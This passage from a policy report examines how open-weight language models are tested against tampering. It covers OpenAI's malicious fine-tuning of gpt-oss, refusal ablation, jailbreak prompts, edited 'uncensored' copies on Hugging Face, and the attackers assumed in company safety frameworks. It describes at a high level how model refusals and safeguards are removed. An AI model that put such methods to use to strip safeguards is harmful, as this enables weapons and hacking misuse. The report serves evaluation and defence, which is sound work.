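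A count of this kind does not show which attacks each developer tried. Casper and colleagues, whose lead author also worked on the RAND review, addressed that question more directly in an earlier survey. They took the ten organisations with the most downloads on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, and read the documentation for each one's most popular 2025 language model. Their definition of tampering includes steering and other edits as well as fine-tuning. Only the documentation for OpenAI's gpt-oss reported a tampering test. The other nine models included Alibaba's Qwen3, DeepSeek-R1, Google's Gemma 3, Nvidia's Nemotron-Nano and Z.ai's GLM-4.5. Casper and colleagues caution that a developer may run a test without reporting it.

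Six of the ten developers described selecting training data for safety, but some meant data for later training stages, where selection does less to keep dangerous knowledge out of a model. None mentioned training the model to resist tampering. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that grades AI companies on safety, also lists no tamper-resistant safeguards for gpt-oss, Gemma, Llama 4, DeepSeek R1, GLM-4.6 or Qwen3.

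The survey by Casper and colleagues ended in October 2025, before the releases of Gemma 4, DeepSeek V4, Qwen3.8 and Nemotron 3. It covered older models from the same companies, so its findings don't show how those companies tested the newer ones.

### Testing only the released version

Developers used to estimate the harm an open-weight model might do by reporting how often it refused unsafe prompts. Wallace and colleagues cite the 2024 reports on Meta's Llama 3 and Google's Gemma as examples. They object that this tests only the released version, while a determined attacker will use a modified one. Refusal rates still help predict how the model will behave for ordinary users who don't modify it.

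In its later preparedness report for Code World Model, an open-weight programming model, Meta excluded malicious fine-tuning on the stated assumption that a potential malicious user is not an expert in developing language models. Even if most malicious users lack that expertise, they can download a version that an expert has modified.

### OpenAI's attack on gpt-oss

OpenAI made the opposite assumption in 2025. Before the company released gpt-oss, Wallace and colleagues attacked the model using OpenAI's best methods for reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding the outputs the trainer wants.

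Wallace and colleagues assumed an attacker with machine-learning expertise, strong training infrastructure, the ability to collect data on a harmful subject, and at least a million dollars' worth of computing time. This attacker could not build a comparable model from scratch but could train an existing one much further. They used a near-final copy of gpt-oss-120b, the larger of the two models in the release.

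Wallace and colleagues first removed the model's refusals by rewarding it for complying with unsafe prompts. Its refusal rate fell to nearly 0%, and its score on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, stayed the same. They then trained the model to be as capable as possible in biology and, separately, in hacking.

#### Biology

For biology, Wallace and colleagues trained the model to search the web while it reasoned. They trained it on public and in-house biology questions and on laboratory procedures into which another OpenAI model, o3, had inserted errors. They added these procedures because the model lagged furthest behind human experts at finding such errors.

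OpenAI compared the result with a version of o3 that does not refuse, and with three open-weight models: DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking. It had judged o3 to be below its "High" level of biological risk, which a model reaches when it gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. The non-profit SecureBio contributed four more tests.

| Biology test | Fine-tuned gpt-oss against o3 | Against other open-weight models |
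|---|---|---|
| Tacit knowledge (multiple choice) | One point higher | About level with Kimi K2 |
| ProtocolQA (errors in laboratory procedures) | Lower | Slightly above DeepSeek R1-0528 |
| Gryphon (written answers on making a biological threat) | Lower | Within the noise of all three |
| TroubleshootingBench (errors in unpublished procedures) | Lower | Clearly higher |
| Average of SecureBio's four tests | About level | 3 to 5 points above DeepSeek R1-0528 with web search |

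The Gryphon test shows that a refusal rate can be misleading. The released gpt-oss scored zero because it refused every question, but after malicious fine-tuning it scored above the expert level of about 20%. On ProtocolQA, where refusals were not the obstacle, the fine-tuned model still scored below the expert level of 54%.

Wallace and colleagues did not fine-tune the comparison models or give them the same tools. When those models refused Gryphon questions, the testers used jailbreak prompts and repeated attempts to get answers. They included Perplexity Deep Research, a commercial product apparently based on DeepSeek R1, to estimate how much web search would help an open-weight model. They acknowledge that they underestimated what an attacker could do with the other models. OpenAI concluded that releasing gpt-oss would add little risk, and this bias made that conclusion harder to reach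 because it exaggerated gpt-oss's lead over its rivals.

Wallace and colleagues say they lacked the capacity to fine-tune every comparison model. Refusal ablation would have taken fewer resources and made the comparison more equal. It would have helped mainly on Gryphon, because the other tests consist of harmless questions that models seldom refuse. It also could not have given the comparison models the web-search skills that gpt-oss gained from its training.

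#### Hacking

The testers trained gpt-oss to hack using 264 "capture the flag" challenges, in which a player breaks into a deliberately vulnerable program to find a hidden piece of text. The model had a computer terminal and web access, but the testers blocked sites that published solutions. They reserved the professional-level challenges for the final test.

The training made little difference. Scores on the professional challenges rose slightly, but within the margin of error, and remained below o3's. Wallace and colleagues also tested the models on five simulated networks that require a model to chain several steps. No model solved any of them without hints.

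The original gpt-oss never refused a hacking task. It failed mostly through poor time management, mistakes with tools and giving up too early. It didn't attempt a web search in 74% of runs, and searching turned up something useful in only 4%.

Repeated attempts worked better than extra training. Wallace and colleagues estimated that the model would solve 75% of the professional challenges with 367 tries at each. An attacker searching public code for flaws could tolerate that many failures, but one trying to stay unnoticed on a live network probably could not.

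The hacking result may not apply to newer models. Wallace and colleagues admit that their training data was small and included no real, previously unknown software flaws. Z.ai has since obtained far larger gains from further training. Its model card, *GLM-5.3* (2026), attributes every improvement over GLM-5.2 to training after the base model was complete. On ExploitBench, which measures how far a model gets in turning a known flaw into a working attack, the score rose from 24.4 to 54.4. GLM-5.2's weights had been public for two months by then, so other well-funded groups could have trained it further, though they may not have had Z.ai's data or methods. A test limited to activation edits would miss the added hacking ability that such training can produce.

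#### What an activation edit could have added

Wallace and colleagues do not report editing activations, although one of the "uncensored" models they cite as a precedent is an abliterated version of a DeepSeek model. The omission probably had little effect on their worst-case estimate, because the model refused almost nothing after fine-tuning and had refused nothing in the hacking tests to begin with.

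In the study, most of the improvement on biology came from removing refusals and adding web search. An attacker might therefore reach much of the fine-tuned model's performance by ablating refusals in the released model, which could already browse, and connecting it to a search tool. The study did not test that combination, so it leaves open whether a hobbyist could do most of what it attributes to an attacker with a million-dollar budget.

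After gpt-oss was released, people did choose abliteration, the less demanding method. Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* reports that hundreds of abliterated versions of the model have appeared. The number shows that the edit is popular, but not how many people use these versions or what they use them for.

#### What the outside reviewers saw

The outside experts OpenAI asked to review its method included METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities. METR received an early draft of the paper, a description of the training data, and transcripts of tests on a fine-tuned version of o4-mini, an OpenAI model used to develop the method. It then met the researchers. In its account of the review, METR (2025) does not mention having access to gpt-oss itself, through prompts or weights.

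OpenAI also limited what the reviewers could recommend. A suggestion had to concern catastrophic risk, improve the tests or the fine-tuning, and be feasible within 14 business days. METR did not assess whether OpenAI should release the weights, and OpenAI did not ask it to consider attackers with more resources than the study assumed, such as a biology start-up that retrains the model extensively and publishes the result.

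METR made 17 recommendations and marked six as urgent, none of which concerned activation edits. One urgent recommendation was to report refusal rates before and after fine-tuning, so that readers could tell a refusal from a lack of ability. Another was to state the attacker's assumed skill, data and computing power. OpenAI says it adopted nine of the recommendations, while METR counts eight, plus one it considers partly addressed.

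OpenAI partly addressed the recommendation to publish clear criteria for a "High" rating. It replied that it had registered thresholds internally in advance, but it did not share them. The thresholds matter because the assessment depended heavily on ProtocolQA, which METR notes was the only one of OpenAI's four biology tests where o3 had not already exceeded the expert level. The fine-tuned gpt-oss also fell short on ProtocolQA, but readers cannot tell what score would have stopped the release.

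METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI had to approve its account before publication. At OpenAI's request, METR removed a comparison between the draft and the published paper. METR says its conclusions did not change.

Wallace and colleagues write that their findings were one factor in OpenAI's decision to release gpt-oss in August 2025. They judged the added risk small because the fine-tuned model was generally weaker than o3 and other open-weight models nearly matched it in biology. Transformer reported that DeepSeek and Alibaba released models of similar ability within weeks without presenting comparable evaluations.

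### Inkling: removing refusals without adding skills

Thinking Machines, an American AI company, used a lighter version of OpenAI's approach for its open-weight models Inkling and Inkling-Small. The company's *A Safe Path to Open Weights* describes internal tests, external testing and a fine-tuning study. The internal tests covered the models' knowledge of dangerous subjects and ability to apply it, as well as their responses to direct requests for harmful content and to harmful prompts in 17 languages with text, images and audio.

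In the fine-tuning study, the company trained both models to comply with harmful requests and then tested their skills in hacking and in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear subjects. The modified models gave no new help and remained comparable to existing open-weight models. The company does not report the scores or say whether it also removed refusals from the comparison models. If those models still refused some requests, Inkling would have looked more dangerous relative to them, as in OpenAI's study.

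Unlike OpenAI, Thinking Machines does not describe training its models to become better at biology or hacking, so its study indicates what an attacker could get from skills the models already had. Testers could have learned the same thing with less work by using refusal ablation. The company reports no test that used this technique, though it evidently knows about it, because it cites the finding by Arditi and colleagues to explain why refusals are a shallow protection.

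Four outside organisations tested Inkling before release. Scale AI looked for general misuse, Handshake AI tested conversations with vulnerable users, FAR.AI tried to draw out dangerous skills, and Apollo Research looked for scheming and sabotage. Thinking Machines says the four had "early access" but not whether they could fine-tune the model or edit its activations. The type of access is especially important for FAR.AI's tests, because the toolkit it developed for comparing fine-tuning with ablation requires the weights.

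The company recommends giving vetted safety researchers white-box access to a model as one stage before its full release. It compares this testing to crash tests for cars, and points out that researchers discovered how easily refusals can be removed only because they could study open weights. It does not report having included this stage for Inkling.

### The two-week delay of GLM-5.3

Z.ai staged the release of GLM-5.3 because of the model's hacking skills. The company announced that it would hold back the weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened its safeguards (Axios, *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*, 14 August 2026). Selected security partners could use the model in controlled environments in the meantime. Z.ai has since published the weights on Hugging Face.

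Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI told Reuters he knew of no Chinese developer that had previously publicly cited safety as a reason for delaying the release of weights, according to eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*. Concordia AI wrote a risk-management framework with Z.ai, so it is not an independent observer.

Such a delay can give defenders time to find and repair flaws before attackers have the same tool. Z.ai claims that its models have found more than 2,400 security flaws, some in the core of the Linux operating system. The partners could also report requests that the safeguards wrongly allowed or blocked. But two weeks is a short time to repair widely used software, and the delay has no further effect once the weights are public.

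The added safeguards are meant to reject malicious requests and allow legitimate defensive work. Z.ai acknowledged that it could not control how people modified the model after release, so an evaluation of the safeguards would need to test how well they withstand editing. The model card reports scores for programming, general work and hacking, but no safety-test results. The scores include 84.5% on CyberGym, a test of finding known software flaws, where the model narrowly beat the private models Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol.

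The framework by Z.ai and Concordia AI lists changes to activations among the attacks that developers should simulate, but Z.ai does not report any such tests in the model card. It may have run them during the two weeks.

### Tests by government institutes

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, tested Z.ai's previous model after its release. For its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), CAISI downloaded the weights and ran the model on its own servers. It could therefore have edited activations, but it tested the safeguards only with prompts. CAISI reports that it used no version with its safeguards removed or abliterated, and it calls the results a lower bound on how easily people could misuse the model.

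They chose the most effective of 30 published jailbreaks for each model and tried it on 30 openly malicious hacking requests. GLM-5.2 refused most of them, and the jailbreaks often made its answers less detailed, so it looked moderately robust. The results of Dombrowski and colleagues suggest that refusal ablation might have led to a different conclusion.

GLM-5.2 never refused on ten practical tasks that involved developing an attack on real software, so ablation could not have lowered its refusal rate there. Ablation could have affected the biology results more, because the model refused some of those requests, although less often than the American models did. CAISI scored the biology answers for compliance and detail but not for accuracy, so even an ablated model's score would not have shown whether its help was useful.

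The British and American institutes tested Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, before its weights were public. Moonshot had opened the model to users on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. The joint assessment, UK AISI / CAISI (2026), appeared on 23 July. It covers only hacking, and the institutes say Moonshot's hosting of the model limited which tests they could run. They do not report any fine-tuning or activation edits, and they do not say whether they had access to the weights.

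Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting to develop attacks. It scored 32% on ExploitBench, compared with 24% for GLM-5.2, but never ran the attacker's own code on the target, which is the most serious result. The leading private models did so on about half of the 41 tasks. In a simulated attack on a company network, Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of 32 steps and finished the whole attack in one of ten attempts. The network had no active defenders and was deliberately built with a route for attackers.

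That result also shows how quickly the OpenAI study has become dated. In August 2025, gpt-oss could not complete any of five simulated networks without hints. The two studies used different networks, so their scores are not directly comparable. But developers can no longer assume that an open-weight model will fail at long hacking tasks no matter what an attacker does to it.

Government testing of open-weight models before release may remain rare in the United States. MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, notes that the administration's voluntary review programme apparently excludes these models.

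### Who had access to the weights

The table compares what each tester reported. "Not reported" means that the documents mention no such test or access.

| Model and tester | Prompt attacks | Fine-tuning | Activation edits | Outside testers with white-box access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss, Wallace and colleagues | Jailbreaks on comparison models | Yes, to remove refusals and add skills | Not reported | Not reported |
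| Inkling, Thinking Machines | Yes | Yes, to remove refusals | Not reported | Four outside testers, level of access not reported |
| GLM-5.3, Z.ai | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported | Selected partners, level of access not reported |
| GLM-5.2 after release, CAISI | Yes | None to remove safeguards | None to remove safeguards | Yes, through the public weights |
| Kimi K3 before weight release, UK AISI / CAISI | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported |

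The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) points out that testing an open-weight model only through its inputs and outputs cannot reveal the risks of modifying it. It recommends audits with full access, including tests of the worst an attacker could achieve by fine-tuning. The same access would let outside auditors edit activations, which they could do before using any computing power for training.

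Companies have good reason to keep outsiders away from a private model's weights, because each additional copy is another opportunity for theft. This reason is weaker when the company plans to publish the weights, but it still matters because the tests might persuade the company not to publish, and a leak would make the weights available regardless. A developer can reduce the risk of a leak by letting auditors read and edit activations on its own servers, through tools that don't allow anyone to copy the model.

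Timing limits the value of an outside test as much as access does. CAISI could run any attack on GLM-5.2, but only after Z.ai had published the weights and could no longer recall them. METR was involved early enough to influence the tests of gpt-oss, but it worked from documents and transcripts. An auditor with white-box access during a delay like the one for GLM-5.3 could have run its own attacks before release, and two weeks is ample time for refusal ablation.

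## Which attackers company safety frameworks assume

Many large AI companies have published frontier safety frameworks, which are rules for testing and releasing their most capable models. The frameworks link dangerous capabilities to required safeguards, and Zhang describes them as nested if-then commitments. For example, if a model's measured ability in biology reaches a certain level, the company must add protections, limit access or keep the model to itself.

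To set such a level, a company has to make assumptions about who might misuse the model. A model may help a novice build a weapon only after someone has removed its refusals, so the company has to decide whether to assume the novice has the original model or an edited one.

### The attackers in twelve frameworks

Zhang compared the frameworks that twelve developers had published by 21 April 2026 and collected every description of an attacker who wanted help with hacking or with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Eight developers described an attacker who wanted help with these weapons, and seven described one who wanted help with hacking. Cohere, Naver, Nvidia and xAI described neither.

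The start-up Magic gave the most specific description, an attacker with the skills of a talented computer-science undergraduate, three months and $1 million worth of computing power. Amazon assumes a hacker with an undergraduate's understanding of offensive operations. Microsoft describes some of its skill levels by education. An expert, for example, has a PhD in a related field. For novel weapons, Anthropic describes "moderately resourced expert-backed teams".

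Zhang found that labels such as "low-skilled" and "well-resourced" were often undefined. Testers still have to decide how many attempts to allow, how long to work and whether to retrain the model, and two companies that use the same label may decide differently. Several companies also promise realistic tests. Microsoft, for instance, wants testers to extrapolate from their own resources to those of an attacker. Zhang points out that nobody can check such a promise unless the company specifies who the attacker is.

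Google DeepMind's reasoning about weapons depends on the weights staying private. The company argues that the people who would gain most from a model's help have low to medium resources and are unlikely to match a cybercrime syndicate's ability to steal weights. But Google also publishes open-weight models, the Gemma series, which the same people can download on the day of release.

G42, a technology company in the United Arab Emirates, is the only one of the twelve whose description of an attacker, as Zhang quotes it, includes a way of changing the model. It lists fine-tuning, along with prompt engineering and tool use by AI agents. None of the descriptions in the survey mentions activation edits.

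Most of the developers that describe attackers in detail keep the weights of their best models private. Zhang notes that major open-weight developers such as DeepSeek and MiniMax have largely not published such descriptions, although they can do the least about misuse after a release. Nvidia publishes open-weight models and has a safety framework, but Zhang found no description of an attacker in it.

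### Skill at tampering and skill at causing harm

Most of these descriptions classify attackers by how much they know about weapons or hacking. Removing a model's refusals takes a different skill, and someone may have one without the other. For example, a programmer who can edit activations may know nothing about microbiology.

Zhang's taxonomy keeps the two apart. "Prior domain knowledge" covers biology, hacking and similar fields, and "technical sophistication" covers what a person can do with AI. Technical sophistication has five levels:

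| Level | What the attacker can do |
|---|---|
| Basic | Write prompts for an existing service |
| Intermediate | Run a model on equipment they control |
| Advanced | Build tools and automated workflows around a model |
| Expert | Change the weights through fine-tuning, refusal ablation or pre-training |
| Pioneer | Achieve things with models that the field had thought impossible |

Zhang puts refusal ablation on the same level as pre-training a model from scratch. That overstates how hard it is to ablate refusal in small and medium-sized models, since ablation requires no training.

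The required skill level also falls once someone else has edited the model. A person who downloads the edited copy only has to run it, which is an Intermediate skill. If someone offers the copy through a website, a Basic user can use it.

Zhang recommends matching the tests to the attacker's level. Testers worried about Basic attackers might try prompts, and those worried about Experts might add fine-tuning and systematic searches for effective prompts. This works for a hosted model, because unskilled customers can only use the version the company serves. With an open-weight model, it could lead testers to test only prompts when unskilled attackers will be using a copy edited by an expert.

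Zhang describes two hypothetical attackers. One is a radicalised graduate researcher in microbiology who works alone in a shared university laboratory, has less than $1,000 and plans for one to six months. The other is a criminal group of five people with $50,000 to $1 million who want results within a week. Zhang rates the researcher Intermediate and the group Advanced. On Zhang's scale, neither could remove a model's refusals, but both could run a copy from which someone else had removed them. An evaluator who assumed they had only the released version would therefore underestimate what they could do.

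### OpenAI: fine-tuning for capability, jailbreaks for safeguards

OpenAI still relies on the second version of its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), from April 2025. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) called it the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. In August, the company used it to assess a forthcoming model, Astra. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that the company could not rule out that Astra had "critical" hacking ability, the highest level in the framework.

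OpenAI's safety framework defines a novice as "anyone with a basic relevant technical background". To judge whether a model gives novices dangerous help with biology or chemistry, the company compares that help with what they could get from unlimited access to the tools available in 2021. A model reaches the "critical" level if an expert could use it to develop a highly dangerous new threat. The framework also mentions terrorists and professional hackers but does not describe their skills or resources.

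In capability evaluations, OpenAI's testers try to find everything the assumed attacker could extract. They use a version of the model that almost never refuses on safety grounds and the best available supporting software. They also adapt the test to the access an attacker would have. The framework's example is fine-tuning "if the weights will be released".

Leaving activation edits out of that example makes little difference to a capability score. OpenAI does not prescribe how testers should remove a model's refusals, so they could use fine-tuning, refusal ablation or both. The score will be sound in this respect as long as the model no longer refuses. OpenAI also treats any single round of test results as a lower bound, since people keep finding better ways to draw out a model's abilities.

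The omission matters more for safeguard evaluations. OpenAI can defend releasing a dangerously capable model in three ways. It can argue that users cannot get harmful help from the model, that monitoring will catch misusers before they do too much damage, or that only trustworthy people will have access. Once the weights are public, OpenAI can neither monitor users nor choose them, so it would have to show that the model itself withstands misuse.

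For that purpose, the framework lists refusal training, resistance to jailbreaks, and the removal of dangerous knowledge through unlearning or data filtering. It suggests that expert attackers test these protections and record their success relative to the resources they used. This is a good measure for an open-weight model, and refusal ablation would score very high on it because it gets past ordinary refusals with few resources. But OpenAI requires refusals to be robust only to jailbreaks, and does not mention attackers who change the model to get past them.

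OpenAI's framework mentions activation editing only as a protection, listing activation steering among the methods that could make a model robust. A company that hosts a model can steer its activations towards refusal whenever a request looks dangerous. But someone who has downloaded the model runs it with their own code, so they can remove or reverse the steering. Steering during inference can therefore protect a hosted model but not an open-weight one, a distinction OpenAI does not make.

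OpenAI can avoid relying on weak safeguards by releasing weights only when the model is not dangerously capable even without refusals. Wallace and colleagues took this approach with gpt-oss. The gap would become serious if OpenAI wanted to release the weights of a model that had reached the "High" level and argued that refusals or unlearning made the release safe. The framework's wording would allow the company to support that argument with tests that used only prompts.

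### Meta: people who retrain the model

Meta published version 2 of its *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* in April 2026 and says its standards apply to open releases as well as to hosted and closed ones. For chemical and biological weapons, the company considers small groups with low or moderate skill, well-resourced groups with high skill, and groups with extensive resources. It links each kind of group to a specific outcome. For example, low- and moderate-skill groups might obtain known weapons of medium impact, while a group with extensive resources might develop a new biological agent.

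Meta assumes different attackers for different types of release. It tests a closed model's safeguards against people who can send prompts and know the best current jailbreaks. For open weights, or for a hosted model that customers can fine-tune, it adds people "capable of modifying model behavior through continued training". Meta gives these as examples and says it does not work from a fixed list of techniques, so the framework allows testers to edit activations but does not require it.

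Meta groups open weights with fine-tuning services, which treats two very different attackers alike. A company that sells fine-tuning can screen a customer's training examples, reject them or close the account, and the customer has no access to the activations. Someone who holds the weights faces none of these limits. Tests that assume a fine-tuning customer would miss much of what someone with the weights can do.

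Meta is more demanding in its capability evaluations. Before it releases weights, it trains the model further in the dangerous field to try to find the upper limit of its abilities. Its evaluation of Code World Model was less strict because it left out malicious fine-tuning.

#### Ten attempts

For hacking, Meta also sets an attack budget. It first gives the model simple challenges, such as breaking into a single vulnerable machine. If the model solves fewer than 75% of the challenges in every category, with ten attempts at each challenge, Meta rates its risk as "moderate or lower". If the model does better, Meta tests it on more realistic attacks and treats it as high-risk until those tests are complete.

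Someone who runs a model privately can easily make more than ten attempts at a challenge. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of solving any given challenge on each attempt. It would solve about 65% of the challenges within ten attempts (1 − 0.9¹⁰), which is below Meta's limit, but more than 99% within fifty (1 − 0.9⁵⁰). Real challenges vary in difficulty, so the score would rise more slowly, but Wallace and colleagues' estimate for gpt-oss suggests it could still rise substantially.

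#### Which attacks count towards the 40%

Meta gives an example of how well a model's refusals must work if its risk is above "moderate". On BioTIER, a test that includes information that could support the development of biological weapons, the model must refuse or answer safely at least 80% of the time, and at least 40% of the time against a typical set of attacks. Meta may require more if the model or the type of release is riskier.

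Whether an open-weight model could pass depends on which attacks the set includes. A model with good refusal training might reach 40% against jailbreak prompts but would probably fail against refusal ablation, which removed nearly all of Llama 3.1 8B's refusals in tests by Dombrowski and colleagues.

Meta's wording also leaves unclear whether the model must reach 40% against each attack or across all of them combined. A model that responds safely 50% of the time under each of nine jailbreaks and 2% of the time under refusal ablation would average about 45%. It would pass if Meta combines the results but fail if each attack counts separately. The separate results are the ones that matter, because anyone who wanted to misuse an open-weight model would choose ablation. Meta says its report on each model will list and justify the attacks it used, which would at least let outsiders see whether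 ablation was among them.

### The Concordia AI and Z.AI framework

The framework Tse and colleagues published in November 2026 is for open-weight models near the frontier in dangerous fields. Z.AI helped write it, but it consists of recommendations, so it does not commit the company to following them.

Tse and colleagues judge the risk of a release by four factors: the deployment environment (where and under what controls people will use the model), the threat source (who or what might cause harm), enabling capability (what the model can do without extra safeguards), and societal resilience (how well a society can withstand the harm). A release crosses the risk threshold when the first three factors together exceed what society can absorb.

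#### The four tiers

The framework's four tiers of attacker belong to the threat source. Each tier has its own means of attack:

| Tier | Resources and methods |
|---|---|
| Ordinary users | Existing software, published jailbreaks and other ready-made tools; no changes to the weights |
| Skilled developers | One server, with public tools for fine-tuning and model editing |
| Professional teams | Engineers who can fine-tune all the weights, edit the model and build agents around it |
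| Well-resourced actors | Expertise, private data, money and computing power comparable to a developer's |

Model editing first appears in the second of these four tiers, whereas Zhang puts refusal ablation in the fourth of five. For models that fit on one server, the evidence better supports Tse and colleagues' placement. The largest models don't fit on one server, so editing them would usually take a professional team. Because the difficulty depends on the model's size, a developer can't put model editing in the same tier for every release.

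Tse and colleagues stress that the tiers interact because people in one tier can share edited models with people in another. Developers who considered each tier separately would conclude that ordinary users had only jailbreaks, and would overlook the easiest way for those users to get past refusals, which is to use a model someone else has edited.

#### Lower thresholds for open weights

Tse and colleagues want developers to treat open-weight models as dangerous at a lower level of capability than hosted ones. A hosting company can safely offer a more capable model because it reduces the risk by controlling access. An open-weight release has no such control and reaches all four tiers at once.

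The framework does not specify how much lower the threshold should be. If a developer restricts a hosted model that scores 60 on a test of hazardous capabilities, it could restrict an open-weight one at 55 or at 30 and still follow the recommendation. Tse and colleagues call for judging the four factors together instead of applying a separate test for each. They also allow thresholds to rise over time if the wider community becomes good at finding threats.

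A developer that follows this advice has to avoid counting the effect of tampering twice. The threshold for the model as released is lower partly because attackers can make the model more dangerous afterwards. If testers have removed the refusals and trained the model in a hazardous field, the model's score already includes that increase. Any further reduction in the threshold should then reflect only the lack of monitoring and the larger number of people with access.

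#### Where the framework names activation edits, and where it does not

Tse and colleagues include activation changes in their worst-case tests and want auditors to have full access to a model's weights and internal states. They also warn that people could modify a model at inference time to remove the hidden marks that identify text as AI-generated.

But they define enabling capability by what a well-resourced actor could extract "through fine-tuning". This is defensible if the aim is to find the maximum capability, but it doesn't show what attackers in the other tiers could do. A skilled developer with one server may be unable to train a large model extensively but still able to ablate its refusals.

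Another recommendation in the framework could partly address this omission. Tse and colleagues want developers to estimate the safety gap before training begins. They cite Dombrowski and colleagues, who measured it with both fine-tuning and refusal ablation. A developer that used the same method would test the kind of edit that the definition of enabling capability leaves out.

### How many people could use an edited model?

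Testers might reasonably leave an edit out of an evaluation, even if they know it works, if hardly anyone could use it. The main reason to think so few people could is the cost of hardware. Tse and colleagues expect misuse of the largest open-weight models to be concentrated among well-resourced actors because of the hardware and expertise required.

A model with a trillion parameters takes up 500 gigabytes even when compressed to half a byte per parameter. Holding it in memory would require at least seven Nvidia H100s, chips that AI companies commonly use and that have 80 gigabytes of memory each. Zhang puts the price of an H100 at about $40,000, so seven would cost about $280,000.

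Few violent plotters have had that much money. Zhang cites a study of forty terrorist plots in Western Europe between 1994 and 2013. Nearly all of them cost less than $50,000 in today's dollars. Large models can also be harder to edit well, as Dombrowski and colleagues found with Llama 405B.

If a developer assumes attackers are stronger than they are, it might withhold a useful model from researchers, companies and people defending computer networks because of an attack that almost nobody could carry out.

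The barrier is lower than the purchase price, however, because people can rent chips by the hour, which costs far less than buying them for someone with only a few questions. Getting advice on a laboratory procedure takes much less computing time than running hacking agents against hundreds of targets. The hardware argument is therefore stronger for large-scale hacking than for advice about weapons.

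#### Copies that someone else has edited

A more serious objection is that only one capable group has to edit the model. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, reported that in July 2026 Hugging Face held more than 6,500 models tagged as having had their safeguards removed.

Edited versions of large models can appear quickly. *While AI Industry Frets Over Safeguards, One Company Is Building a Model* (Wright, 2026) described a start-up that launched an edited version of a large open-weight model within weeks of the original's release. The start-up had evidently overcome the hardware barrier, and its customers did not need to know how to edit a model.

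Many attackers could wait that long. Zhang cites timing data for 272 terrorism cases in the United States. Planning took ten days or less in about one in five cases, but more than three months in roughly half. An attacker with no technical skill who plans for three months may only have to wait for an edited copy of the model.

The figure of 6,500 counts uploads. It doesn't measure misuse, because it doesn't show how many people downloaded each model or what they did with it. Uploaders also tag their own models, so some of the tagged models may still refuse requests. One uploader reported that an edited model refused 7.5% of harmful requests. The developer of a tool for removing safeguards told Stokel-Walker that a model without refusals simply answers questions, and that people may want one for harmless reasons.

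There is better evidence that an edited model can both comply with harmful requests and carry them out. In September 2026, Anthropic tested a recent open-weight model on known flaws in web browsers, and it produced working attacks in 12% of its attempts. In separate tests, a version without its safeguards complied with every harmful request. Because the tests were separate, they do not show how often the edited version would write a working attack when openly asked for one, but they suggest that the model's refusals would not be much of an obstacle.

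Platforms could make edited models harder to find, but they have enforced their policies unevenly. The content policy that Stokel-Walker examined forbids models designed to gain unauthorised access to computers or to generate malicious code. In early October the platform removed one edited model that its creator had advertised for offensive hacking. Others with similar descriptions stayed up, and the company did not explain why. A model without refusals does not clearly break the policy unless its creator states a harmful purpose. Arditi told Stokel-Walker of feeling "a bit torn" about such models.

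Removing modified models from a platform would not stop someone from sharing just the refusal direction and a short program that applies it to the official weights.

#### What each attacker has to be able to do

The disagreement about realism is easier to settle if testers separate making an edit from running the edited model. Making the edit takes skill and enough hardware for the model, but only one person or group has to do it. Anyone running the edited model privately needs the hardware but not the skill, and anyone using a copy hosted by someone else needs neither.

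Expensive hardware should therefore reduce the number of private users of the largest models, but those users can still avoid refusals, because anyone who can afford to run the official version can usually run an edited copy for the same price. Testers should assume that a capable group has already removed the refusals, and then vary the user's budget, time and knowledge. For example, they could give biology novices an ablated model and a few hours of computing time, or simulate a small criminal group with a week and enough money for thousands of hacking attempts.

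The hardware argument hardly applies to a model small enough to run on an ordinary computer. The developer of a very large model could reasonably assume fewer users if it also considers smaller versions. Tse and colleagues want worst-case tests to cover quantisation, which stores the weights less precisely to save memory, and distillation, which trains a smaller model to imitate a larger one. Both can make a model's abilities available to people who could not run the original.

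### The frameworks compared

The entries for Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Microsoft, Nvidia and G42 come from Zhang's survey. Zhang collected only descriptions of attackers, so a dash marks a point the survey did not cover.

| Framework | Attackers described | Tampering named | Special treatment of open weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Novices with a basic technical background, experts, terrorists, professional hackers | Fine-tuning; activation steering only as a safeguard | Fine-tuning in capability evaluations |
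| Meta | Groups ranging from low skill to high skill and extensive resources | Continued training | Training in dangerous fields before release; safeguard tests against people who retrain the model |
| Google DeepMind | People with low to medium resources for weapons; well-resourced states for hacking | – | – |
| Anthropic | People with basic technical backgrounds up to well-resourced teams, for weapons only | – | – |
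| Microsoft | Low-skilled people up to well-resourced experts | – | – |
| Nvidia | None | – | – |
| G42 | A person with introductory biology experience; "a determined actor" | Fine-tuning | – |
| Concordia AI and Z.AI, Tse and colleagues | Ordinary users, skilled developers, professional teams, well-resourced actors | Fine-tuning, weight edits, activation edits, pruning, quantisation, distillation and others | Lower capability thresholds; worst-case tests of tampered versions |

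## What laws and official guidance require

Neither the EU's AI rules nor the main American texts explicitly require developers to test activation edits. Several set general duties that such a test could help developers meet, and one EU regulation lets officials edit a model themselves. The most detailed European wording is in a voluntary code, so its force depends on how the code relates to the law.

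### Which European rules bind

Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required providers of the most advanced general-purpose models to evaluate them for systemic risks. These are risks specific to highly capable models and serious enough to affect the whole EU market, such as help with biological weapons or large cyberattacks. The law presumes that a model is among the most advanced if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations.

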